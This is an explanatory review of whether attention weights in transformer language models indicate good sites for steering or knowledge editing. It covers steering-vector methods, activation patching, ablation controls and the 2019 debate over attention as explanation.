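# Whether attention patterns show where a language model's representations can be edited

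## Attention, representations and what it means to edit them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. At every layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's representation. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token's representation to another's. It computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much each token's representation draws on each earlier token's.

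Attention weights are easy to collect and look good as a heat map, so researchers use them to choose where to edit a model when they want to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse fewer requests or to correct a factual error. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are a good guide. Much of the evidence comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026, several of which used models far smaller than commercial ones.

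### One token through one layer

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model should predict "Rome". If each word is one token, the token to follow is "in", because it is the last one and the model predicts the next word from the representation at that position. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), that representation is a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. By the middle layers it holds much more than the word "in", because every earlier layer has added to it.

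The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies each token's representation by three of these matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of "in" with the key of every token up to and including "in" itself. Writing i for the position of "in", j for the position it is compared with and d for the length of the query and key vectors, the score is

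sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running from the first token to position i

Suppose the scores for "The", "Colosseum", "is" and "in" are 1, 2, 0 and 0. The attention weights are then about 0.22, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.08. The attention mass on a set of tokens is the sum of their weights, so "The" and "in" together have a mass of about 0.31. The weights always add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. In practice, the first token often receives a large share of the weight regardless of its meaning, and researchers call such a token an attention sink.

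Next the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. In the example, the sum is 61% of the value vector for "Colosseum", 22% of the one for "The", and a little of the other two. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts the result back to full length, and the model adds it to the representation of "in". Every head in the layer makes its own addition. The old contents of the representation stay in place unless some later component cancels them.

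The feed-forward step, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), comes last and works on each token's representation separately. The model multiplies the representation by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the product back to the representation. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this step as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second writes out what the model has associated with them. The updated representation of "in" then enters the next layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) gives the whole calculation, including the normalisation steps left out here.

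### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head's queries and keys set the attention weights, which determine where it reads. The values and output matrix determine what the head copies from there, which is the content that those weights multiply. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two steps are mathematically separable because they use different sets of matrices.

An attention map shows where a head reads, but not what it copies. A head that puts a weight of 0.61 on "Colosseum" could be copying the landmark's country, its language, its grammatical number or almost nothing. If a token's value vector is close to zero, a head can give it most of its attention and still move hardly any information. Ferrando and colleagues make this objection to measures that rely on attention weights alone, which leave out the size of the vectors being weighted.

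Experiments can separate where a head reads from the content it passes on. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) did this in transformers that run the same layers several times, including small models that follow links in a graph. In run 1, the model had to follow a link from C to D. In run 2, it had to follow a link from A to B, but the input also contained a link from C to E. The researchers copied only one head's attention weights from run 1 into run 2. If attention weights carry only the place to read, the head should look up C among run 2's links and the model should answer E. If the researchers instead copy the head's whole output, the model should answer D, the content from run 1.

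That is mostly what happened. Copying the attention weights produced E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the output produced D in 80.9%. For Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, the corresponding rates were 71.1% and 93.8% on an equivalent puzzle about who holds a letter after a series of handovers. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) contains a similar result for a group of attention heads in Gemma-9B. Copying attention weights from another prompt raised the score of the object at the newly selected position by 6.79, but raised the score of an object found only in the other prompt by 0.26.

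Where those heads read from mattered a great deal. Elsewhere, the copied content matters more. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), swapping only one head's attention weights recovered 0.35 of an effect on the answer, while swapping only what it copied recovered 0.88, so someone looking only at that head's attention map would have missed most of what it did. Swapping the content recovered more in the examples from three of the four prompt arrangements, and in the fourth both swaps had substantial effects.

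### Three kinds of edit

People use "editing a model" for at least three different operations. Steering changes activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. The usual recipe is to add a vector v to a token's representation at a chosen layer:

x → x + εv

Here ε sets the strength and direction of the push, which lasts only while it is applied. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) obtains v by comparing prompts that contain an instruction, such as one to play a person afraid of marriage, with prompts that lack it.

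Knowledge editing changes the stored weights, the matrices that the model learned in training. An editor who wanted the model to place the Colosseum in Paris would alter some of those matrices, and the change would persist in every later conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the usual first step as finding the feed-forward blocks that store the fact. (The word "weights" is unlucky here. Stored weights are fixed after training, while the model computes attention weights afresh for each text.)

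One can also change the attention weights directly. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, add a constant to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax. In the Colosseum example, adding 2 to the scores of "The" and "in" would raise their joint attention mass from 0.31 to about 0.77. The head would draw more from those two tokens, but the value vectors in that layer would stay the same.

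For this reason, successfully changing attention weights does not by itself show where steering or knowledge editing will work. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) studied audio language models that heard six speakers in turn and had to describe what one of them talked about. Adding a constant to the attention scores of a hundred heads made the models describe whichever speaker Das chose in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. Changing where those heads attend can therefore redirect the output. Separate experiments are needed to test whether adding a vector to the same speaker's tokens, or changing the stored weights, would also change the description.

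How much of steering's effect can be reproduced by editing attention alone seems to depend on the model. Wu and colleagues steered their graph models with a learned transformation of the representations, which raised accuracy on one task from 39.2% to 99.7%. When they transplanted only the resulting attention weights into an unsteered run, accuracy reached 61.6%, a little over a third of the gain. In Ouro, the same kind of transplant gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering.

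### Tokens, heads and layers

An edit site has a token position, a layer and a component within that layer, such as a head. The question of whether attention shows where to edit therefore has three parts, each with different evidence.

At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues learn a steering vector from whichever of four tokens at the end of the prompt attends most to the instruction. Using attention to choose the tokens avoids having to test every combination across layers, which would be infeasible because Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and so 4³² possible combinations. However, they then add the vector at every token, so even a good choice of token to learn from is not quite evidence that the edit belongs at that token.

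Attention patterns might identify the right heads to edit or the right layers, but showing that they do one does little to show that they do the other. Das compares ways of ranking the 1,024 or 1,600 heads of an audio model by how they attend to the relevant stretch of sound. Davarmanesh and colleagues score layers by how often their heads attend to the instruction significantly more than chance would predict. Their kind of steering adds a vector to the whole representation without selecting any heads, so its success is not evidence that a particular list of heads is right.

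### How researchers test a site

Localisation is the claim that a behaviour or a piece of information depends on a particular site. The standard test is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher saves an activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

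Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that works into one that fails tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, disrupting one changes nothing, even though both matter. A patch also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre can reveal where the model handles the landmark, but not where it represents that the sentence is in English.

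Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting one head's output to zero to see whether "Rome" becomes less likely. The component may never have output zero in training, so some of the damage can come from giving later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Researchers sometimes use the component's average output instead of zero.

Ablation is also easy to get wrong in code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed part of the attention output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated results for individual heads (a correlation of 0.057) and shared none of their five most important heads.

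Even a correct ablation needs a comparison, because removing almost any part of a network may do some harm. In a matched random control, the researcher also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Huang picked five heads using half of a word-copying task and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by roughly a third. For random heads from the same layers, the average was 0.051, or about 5%, and none of 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five. This is good evidence that the five heads matter, but weaker evidence that they matter for copying in particular. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, and in a larger rerun the difference between the two tasks could not be distinguished from what random heads produce (p = 0.274).

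For heads chosen by attention, a control matched only by layer may be too easy to beat, since any head that attends heavily to the input might do as well. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) therefore adds a control of random heads with a similar attention mass on the image. One random draw is also not enough, because on one of the models that Das tested, five layer-matched draws differed in accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points.

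### Function tokens, content tokens and the dispute

Function tokens, such as articles, prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, have a mainly grammatical role. Content tokens carry specific meaning, and *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) includes nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in this group. Studies draw the boundary between the two groups in different places.

Researchers disagree about whether attention maps show where to edit a model's representations. Davarmanesh and colleagues argue that a token's attention to an instruction tracks how active the relevant concept is at that token, and so shows where to learn a steering vector and which layers to steer. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model but doesn't show where an intervention will help. A third position is that attention takes little compute to use as a source of candidate sites,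 but interventions must confirm them. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, applies a similar standard to internal measurements in general, judging them by the results of the actions they lead to.

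## The view that attention shows where to edit

In a January 2026 preprint, Davarmanesh and colleagues make the strongest case that attention can guide an edit. They begin a prompt with an instruction, which they call a prefix, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." They claim that a token's attention to the prefix tracks how active the concept is at that token. If so, a token that attends strongly to this prefix should have a lot of "fear of marriage" in its representation, which would make it a good place to learn a steering vector for that fear.

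The idea is plausible because any information about the prefix in the last tokens of a prompt must have reached them through attention, either directly or through tokens in between. But attention at a given layer measures only what a token takes in at that layer, and the token may also contain information from earlier layers. For example, a token could take in the concept at layer 10 and still contain it at layer 20 without attending to the prefix there.

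Davarmanesh and colleagues call their measure a heuristic and defend it because they find that steering works better when they follow it. The strength of this evidence depends on what they compare the measure with.

### How attention guides the steering vector

The researchers turn each of 400 short statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", into a prompt that asks what the model thinks of it. Half of the prompts get the prefix. All of them end in the same four tokens of the chat template, which mark where the model's reply begins: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. The researchers consider only these four tokens as places to edit.

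Let mₗ(t, p) be the attention mass that token t puts on the prefix at layer l in prompt p. The token they learn from at layer l is

tₗ = argmaxₜ maxₚ mₗ(t, p)

which is the token with the highest mass on the prefix in any single prompt. (The formula treats each layer as if it had one head.) The choice can change between layers, so the vector for layer 10 might come from the opening marker and the vector for layer 11 from the newline.

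Next they train a small model to predict a label from the chosen token's representation. Earlier methods labelled every prompt 1 if it had the prefix and 0 if it did not. Davarmanesh and colleagues object that a prefix affects some prompts much more than others. Telling a model to act like someone afraid of snakes should change its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but may not change its answer to "What color is the sky?" They replace the 1 with a graded label, the attention mass mₗ(tₗ, p). If the chosen token puts 0.4 of its attention on the prefix, the label is 0.4. Prompts without the prefix are still labelled 0.

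Several algorithms can turn these labels into a vector. The one that worked best is the recursive feature machine, which fits a function f that predicts the label from a representation x and then computes the matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is the direction in which a small change to the representation raises the predicted label fastest, so M shows which directions affect the label most across the n training prompts. The algorithm then refits f, using M to measure how similar representations are, recomputes M, and repeats this several times. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, roughly the direction to which the predicted label is most sensitive.

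The researchers also use attention to rank the layers. For each head and each prompt with the prefix, they add up the attention weights that the chosen token puts on the prefix. They then shuffle that token's weights among the earlier positions 500 times, leaving out the weight on the first token, which is an attention sink, and the weight on the chosen token itself. They count how often the shuffled weights put at least as much on the prefix as the original weights do. With a significance threshold of 0.01, a head's attention to the prefix counts as significant if this happens in no more than about 5 of the 500 shuffles. A layer's score is the fraction of cases, across its heads and the prompts, in which attention to the prefix is significant.

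The last step is to add each layer's vector at the layers they have selected.

### How much the choice of token matters

The researchers tested the method on 512 concepts from an earlier benchmark by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and others. The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, places someone might love, personas such as Aristotle, fields of expertise, and moods. For each concept, the steered model answered five questions, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?", and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept. The researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the best result for each question.

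A score of 78.2% therefore means that, on average, some strength produced an acceptable answer to 78.2% of the questions about a concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe it as the percentage of concepts they could steer, which is slightly different. Someone using the method would have to choose a strength without a judge to pick the best one for each question. This affects every method in the comparison, so the differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves.

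The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using a recursive feature machine and the ordinary labels of 0 and 1. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Concept class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Token chosen by attention | Gain over best fixed token (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% | 72.7% | −1.8 |
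| Places | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 77.9% | +1.2 |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% | 62.7% | +0.2 |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 78.6% | +23.9 |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% | +4.7 |

The choice of token affects how well steering works. A vector learned from the opening marker steers the model towards fears 74.5% of the time, while vectors from the other three tokens do so at most 12.1% of the time. For moods, the closing marker and the newline both reach more than 96%, and the opening marker does worst. When the model was steered towards a fear of bacteria with a vector from the closing marker, its answer was that the scariest thing was being trapped in an endless nightmare. With tokens chosen by attention, its answer was tapeworms in contaminated water, which is closer to the intended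 fear.

Attention mostly finds these differences. It selects the opening marker most often for fears, and the closing marker or the newline most often for moods. This is probably the best evidence for the claim, since the researchers compute the attention before seeing any steered answers.

Choosing tokens by attention scored 78.2% on average. The earlier method, which always used the closing marker, scored 49.3%, and the best single token, the opening marker, scored 61.3%. These gains of 17 to 29 points come from comparisons that use one token for all five classes, even though the table shows that fears and moods need different ones. A tougher benchmark uses the best fixed token for each class (the opening marker for fears and places, and the closing marker for the rest). It averages about 73.5%, 4.7 points below attention.

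All of that gain comes from the experts class, and the changes in the other four classes roughly cancel out. Those changes are small enough that they may well be noise. In another comparison, the researchers tried a longer list of strengths with the same ordinary labels, and the score for places fell from 78% to 73%. The longer list appears to include every strength on the shorter one, and the researchers keep the best answer, so the score should fall only if the model's answers or the judge's verdicts vary from run to run. The 23.9-point gain for experts is much too large to dismiss as noise. No fixed token came close to 78.6% on that class, which suggests that using different tokens at different layers can help.

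The tougher benchmark is also a little unfair to attention, because finding the best fixed token for each class requires the steering results, while selecting tokens by attention does not. The pattern also holds for the four other algorithms tested (linear regression, logistic regression, difference in means and principal component analysis). Attention beat the best fixed token per class by 2.3 to 7.3 points on average, and the experts class gained the most every time.

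However, the gain depends on how the token is chosen. The researchers pick the token with the highest attention to the prefix in any one prompt. They also tried the token with the highest average attention across prompts, which seems at least as natural a measure of how active a concept is. Suppose one token puts 0.6 of its attention on the prefix in one prompt and 0.1 in all the others, while another puts 0.3 on it in every prompt. The first rule picks the first token, and the averaging rule picks the second. With averaging, the score for a recursive feature machine fell from 78.2% to 73.1%, and for places it fell from 77.9% to 52.7%.

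With averaging, attention scores 73.1%, about the same as the best fixed token per class. With the other four algorithms, it also comes within a point of that benchmark. Averaged attention is therefore useful, since it does about as well as knowing the best token for each class in advance, but attention clearly beats the benchmark only when the most extreme prompt decides. Davarmanesh and colleagues do not explain why the most extreme prompt should be a better measure of the concept.

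### Other ways to choose a token

The researchers tested whether one other measure of the prefix's influence would work as well as attention. They chose the token whose representation changes most when they add the prefix, and this did worse. They suggest that a representation can change for reasons unrelated to the concept, for example because the prefix pushes every later token to a new position in the text. The comparison favours their view because it shows that attention carries some information that the size of the change does not.

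They do not report a test with randomly chosen tokens. Such a test would be especially helpful for the experts class, where attention beats every fixed token by mixing tokens across layers. A random mix might capture part of that benefit, since each token would supply a somewhat different vector and the model would receive all of them. Some edits also work at randomly chosen sites. With four candidates and 32 layers, a few dozen random mixes would show whether the mix attention selects is unusual.

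The claim is also limited because the experiment considered only four candidate tokens, all from the chat template at the end of the prompt. The result is evidence for using attention to choose among a few such tokens. It does not show whether attention could find a good token among the words of the statement itself or in a long document.

### Graded labels

Replacing the labels of 0 and 1 with attention produced a larger improvement than choosing the tokens well. On the same 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 78.2% to 94.8%. Scores rose from 72.7% to 91.5% for fears and from 78.6% to 96.5% for experts, but fell from 99.0% to 96.9% for moods, which had little room to improve. The same change raised the average from 50.8% to 83.5% with linear regression instead of a recursive feature machine.

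The first comparison slightly favored graded labels, because the researchers tried ten strengths with them and six with ordinary labels. Since they kept the best answer, more strengths meant more chances to succeed. When they repeated the comparison with the same range of strengths for both, the gap hardly changed. The averages across the five classes were about 78% and 95%.

The large improvement in the vector from using attention as a label supports the claim more directly than the choice of tokens does. Every prompt in the prefixed half contains the same instruction, so if attention to it varied for reasons unrelated to the concept, using it as a label should have added noise and made the vector worse. A good further check, which Davarmanesh and colleagues do not report, would be to shuffle the attention values among the prefixed prompts. If the vector stayed just as good, the benefit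 would come from having varied labels rather than from attention giving each prompt the right label.

The results on larger models are less consistent. With the original 400 statements, graded labels raised the average on Llama 3.3 70B from 74.7% to 83.0% but lowered it on Llama 3.1 70B from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as many statements, Llama 3.3 scored 85.9% with graded labels and 72.1% with ordinary ones, while Llama 3.1 scored 84.3% and 83.4%. Davarmanesh and colleagues take the results with more statements as support for graded labels, because the extra data helped graded labels but helped ordinary ones little or not at all. That is a fair reading, but the two models have the same architecture and size, so it is odd that attention should be so much more informative in one than in the other.

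### Choosing layers

The researchers got all the scores so far by steering every layer except the first, so none of the scores depend on picking layers by attention. They left out the first layer because steering it made the strength hard to tune.

They tested the layer scores separately on 25 concepts, five from each class. For every possible k, they compared steering only the k highest-scoring layers with steering only the k lowest-scoring layers. Steering the high-scoring layers worked much better overall on both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the scores contain information about where steering works.

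Whether to use attention patterns to leave layers out depends on the model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, steering all the layers worked best, so a user who wanted the best performance would have no reason to rank them. On the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, steering around 70 worked best. The most practical finding here is that steering only about half of that model's layers gave comparable results.

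The comparison also uses a weak baseline. In the smaller model, the scores are highest between layers 5 and 20 and close to zero in the first and last few layers, so steering the lowest-ranked layers mostly means steering the two ends of the model. Other work, which the paper cites, found the middle layers most effective in small models. A researcher who followed that finding without looking at attention might have chosen nearly the same layers. As with the tokens, Davarmanesh and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen layers.

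The larger models would make a better test, because the rule of thumb fits them less well. In Llama 3.3 70B, concepts such as places and personas have high scores in two separate groups of layers, 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. In the larger Qwen models examined, the high scores are towards the end. If steering only layers 65 to 75 of the Llama model worked better for personas than steering ten other late layers, that would be hard to explain by depth alone.

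### An earlier edit to single attention weights

Before this method existed, researchers already hoped that attention maps would show good places to edit. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can either recall "Apple" from its training or copy "Google" from the prompt. It copied the false answer in 96% of 10,000 cases. Changing just two attention weights had a large effect.

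Ortu and colleagues measured how much each head's output favoured "Google" over "Apple". Two heads in the last two layers strongly lowered the score for "Google", and at the last token both attended mainly to the word "Google" itself. The researchers multiplied that one attention weight by 5 in each head after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the total no longer had to equal 1. Each head then copied five times as much from "Google", which lowered its score further and raised the share of cases where the true answer won from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same change to three weights raised that share from 30% to about 50%.

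This is an impressive result for a change to two of the 33,264 attention weights that GPT-2 computes for such a prompt. But no one would have found the change from the attention map alone, because at least four other heads also attend to "Google", and they promote it as the answer. Multiplying their weights would presumably have made the model copy the false answer even more often. Ortu and colleagues could tell the two groups of heads apart only because they had measured what each head writes. They then used the attention weights to find which token's weight to change within the heads they had already picked.

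Two groups of researchers repeated the experiment in 2025. One of them, Campregher, Chen and colleagues, added a control with random heads from the same layers of GPT-2 in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. In four random draws, the model mostly kept giving the false answer with multipliers up to 10, so multiplying attention weights in just any head is not enough to change the answer. But they matched the random heads only by layer, and a head that hardly attends to "Google" would change little under any moderate multiplier.

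Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only about half of the original GPT-2 prompts met the requirement that the model know the true answer. After they removed the others, the edit still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. It worked best on prompts about cars, computers and telecommunications. In every other category, the model still favored the false answer most of the time. Many of the product names in the car and computer prompts contain the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model that stops copying the false answer "Google" can copy "Microsoft" instead.

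Campregher and colleagues found that, with a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of cases when the prompt's subject contained it and in 23% when it did not. The difference was much smaller in Pythia, where the edit raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40% even when the subject did not contain the answer.

The edit also did much less in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or multiplying the relevant weight by 5 in the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Davarmanesh and colleagues reached 94.8% on a model of the same family and size, but they used a very different edit that adds a vector at nearly every layer. On a related set of prompts,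 rewording the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") gave 49.8% true answers in GPT-2 without any edit.

Campregher and colleagues also applied the same edit to prompts whose first sentence was true, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple". With a multiplier of 10, correct answers fell below 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia, although the models should have kept answering correctly if the chosen heads suppressed only falsehoods. The heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true, so multiplying their attention weights makes the model less likely to repeat what the prompt just stated.

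## The view that attention describes a model without showing where to edit it

Dangal and Shakya call average attention "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". Their July 2026 preprint tests this idea on text generators. The doubt behind the idea goes back to a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The network produces a vector hₜ for each word t, which also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight αₜ, and the model computes its answer ŷ from the weighted sum:

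ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is a learned vector and σ turns the result into a probability. The tasks included judging film reviews, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge notes, answering questions about news articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to the word, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. For film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between attention and sensitivity averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. Both correlations rose to about 0.65 when they used a simpler network that processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises because the original network mixes information from different words. If the vector for "waste" also contains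 information from the rest of the sentence, the weight on that vector applies to that information as well as to the word.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was discharge notes of patients who did have diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis and changing the attention changed the prediction.

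Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text, which makes it easy to find some that give the same answer. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) contains the same objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations, but also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several, so finding another does not refute it.

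Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on the same kind of recurrent network, using only two-way classification. They trained a second model to copy the first one's outputs while making its attention as different as possible. The second model succeeded and was about as accurate as the first. They then gave each model's attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. This network did better with the original model's weights than with the second model's on three of the four datasets, and the two tied on the fourth. On IMDb reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights.

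The original attention contained real information about which words matter, even though a model could reach the same answers without it. Davarmanesh and colleagues rely on something similar when they use attention as a label for learning a steering vector. For their purpose, attention has to be a useful measurement, but it doesn't have to be the only possible account of the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation, which could be a plausible reason for the output or a faithful account of how the model reached it. Five years later, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still described the debate as unresolved.

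There are good reasons to doubt that either side's results apply directly to today's text generators. The networks in the dispute had one attention layer, placed just before the output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and later layers can build on, or cancel, what earlier heads copied. The networks in the dispute also produced very simple outputs. A typical IMDb review has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 vectors can give the same single probability. A text generator produces probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens, so fewer weightings should leave its output unchanged. Some evidence for this comes from older models. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a second model with different attention did not work for question answering or for inference between sentences.

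Neither paper tested edits. The vector at an unimportant word's position can still be a good place to intervene, because it may hold information from elsewhere in the text. Serrano and Smith came closer to the question of where to edit in another 2019 study. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they found that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes had a very large one.

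### Attention maps that look meaningful

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues extended the doubts to transformers in *LLMs Explain't* (January 2026). They wanted to study how models represent abstraction, for example by checking whether a head attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog". Reading an attention map this way assumes that the representation at the position of "dog" is still about that word in later layers.

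They reported that this assumption failed. By the middle layers, a token's representation pointed in a substantially different direction from its embedding, the vector that entered the first layer. The attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. A convincing pattern in an attention map could therefore come from a model whose input was scrambled.

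The second result is a useful warning, but the evidence for both results is thin. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for the attention experiments, and the only model they name is BERT, which they use for an illustration. They also don't explain how they judged that a map looked structured. A representation can be expected to change direction when every layer adds to it, and the change doesn't show that the information about "dog" is gone.

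The mixing of information between tokens also matters less for editing than for explanation. The steering method of Davarmanesh and colleagues depends on this mixing, because they learn their vectors from tokens that come after the instruction. The results of Abdelhalim and colleagues are a reason to distrust claims about which word relates to which, but they tested no edits, so it remains open whether attention can be used to find a good place to edit.

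### How attention falls with distance

Dangal and Shakya did intervene, but first they measured how much attention a token gives to the token a given distance before it, averaged over every head and layer, in Wikipedia texts. In GPT-2, the average fell from 0.0184 at a distance of 5 tokens to 0.0089 at 10 and 0.0015 at 80, a 92% drop between 5 and 80. Over the same range, it fell 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. In all three models, the decline was steep up to about 40 or 50 tokens and then levelled off.

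Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that some of this follows from arithmetic. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so the weights on several hundred earlier tokens cannot all be large. A single attention sink can also distort the average. At distance 100, LLaMA-1B's average jumped to 3.7 times its value at distance 5 because the measurement included the first token of the text, so they left that distance out.

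They wanted to know whether the decline limits what a model can use. They hypothesized that function tokens act as relays, with a comma or preposition collecting information from nearby words and later tokens reading it from there. If weak attention were limiting this process, giving function tokens more attention should help.

### Adding attention to function tokens

To test the hypothesis, they added a bias to the attention scores before the softmax:

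a′ᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + bⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ + bₘ)

The bias bⱼ equals δ if token j is an article, one of ten common prepositions or one of six punctuation marks, and 0 otherwise. They applied it in every head of every layer, with δ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. They report that setting δ to 2 raised average attention to function tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-1B. In the table of effects, a seed is one repetition with a different random sample, and positive numbers are improvements.

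| Model | Parameters | Seeds | Effect of the bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant gain; best result +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant gain |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | +1.6 on average at distances 10–30, −0.3 at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse; largest loss 5.03 |

It is unclear what these points measure. Dangal and Shakya treat them as changes in the model's behaviour but report them as changes in "degradation", and their only formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance. If the table uses that formula, the experiment shows how one change to attention affects another but doesn't measure the model's predictions.

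The harm to LLaMA-3B may well be noise. Dangal and Shakya call it preliminary because it comes from two seeds. The largest loss also occurred at δ = 0.1, the weakest bias they tried, which can raise a token's attention weight by at most about 11%. It would be odd for such a small increase to do the most damage. The evidence for gains in OPT-1.3B is not much stronger. The best p-value was 0.003, at distance 15, but they could choose from results at five-token intervals and four bias strengths.

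### The size of the change in attention

A rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small for a bias of 2. The bias multiplies a function token's unnormalised weight, exp(sᵢⱼ), by e², or about 7.4. The softmax then divides by a larger total. If a head already has an attention mass of m on function tokens, each of their attention weights grows by a factor of

7.4 / (1 + 6.4m)

With m = 0.31, as in the Colosseum example, the factor is about 2.5, a rise of roughly 150%. The rise would be only 16% to 24% if about 80% of the head's attention were already on function tokens.

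That seems too high to be typical. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and found that about 60% of attention goes to sinks, such as the marker at the beginning of a text and the first newline. Neither is on Dangal and Shakya's list of function tokens. Sinks also can't explain the small rise by absorbing the bias. A head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink has a very small m, so its attention to function tokens should grow almost 7.4 times.

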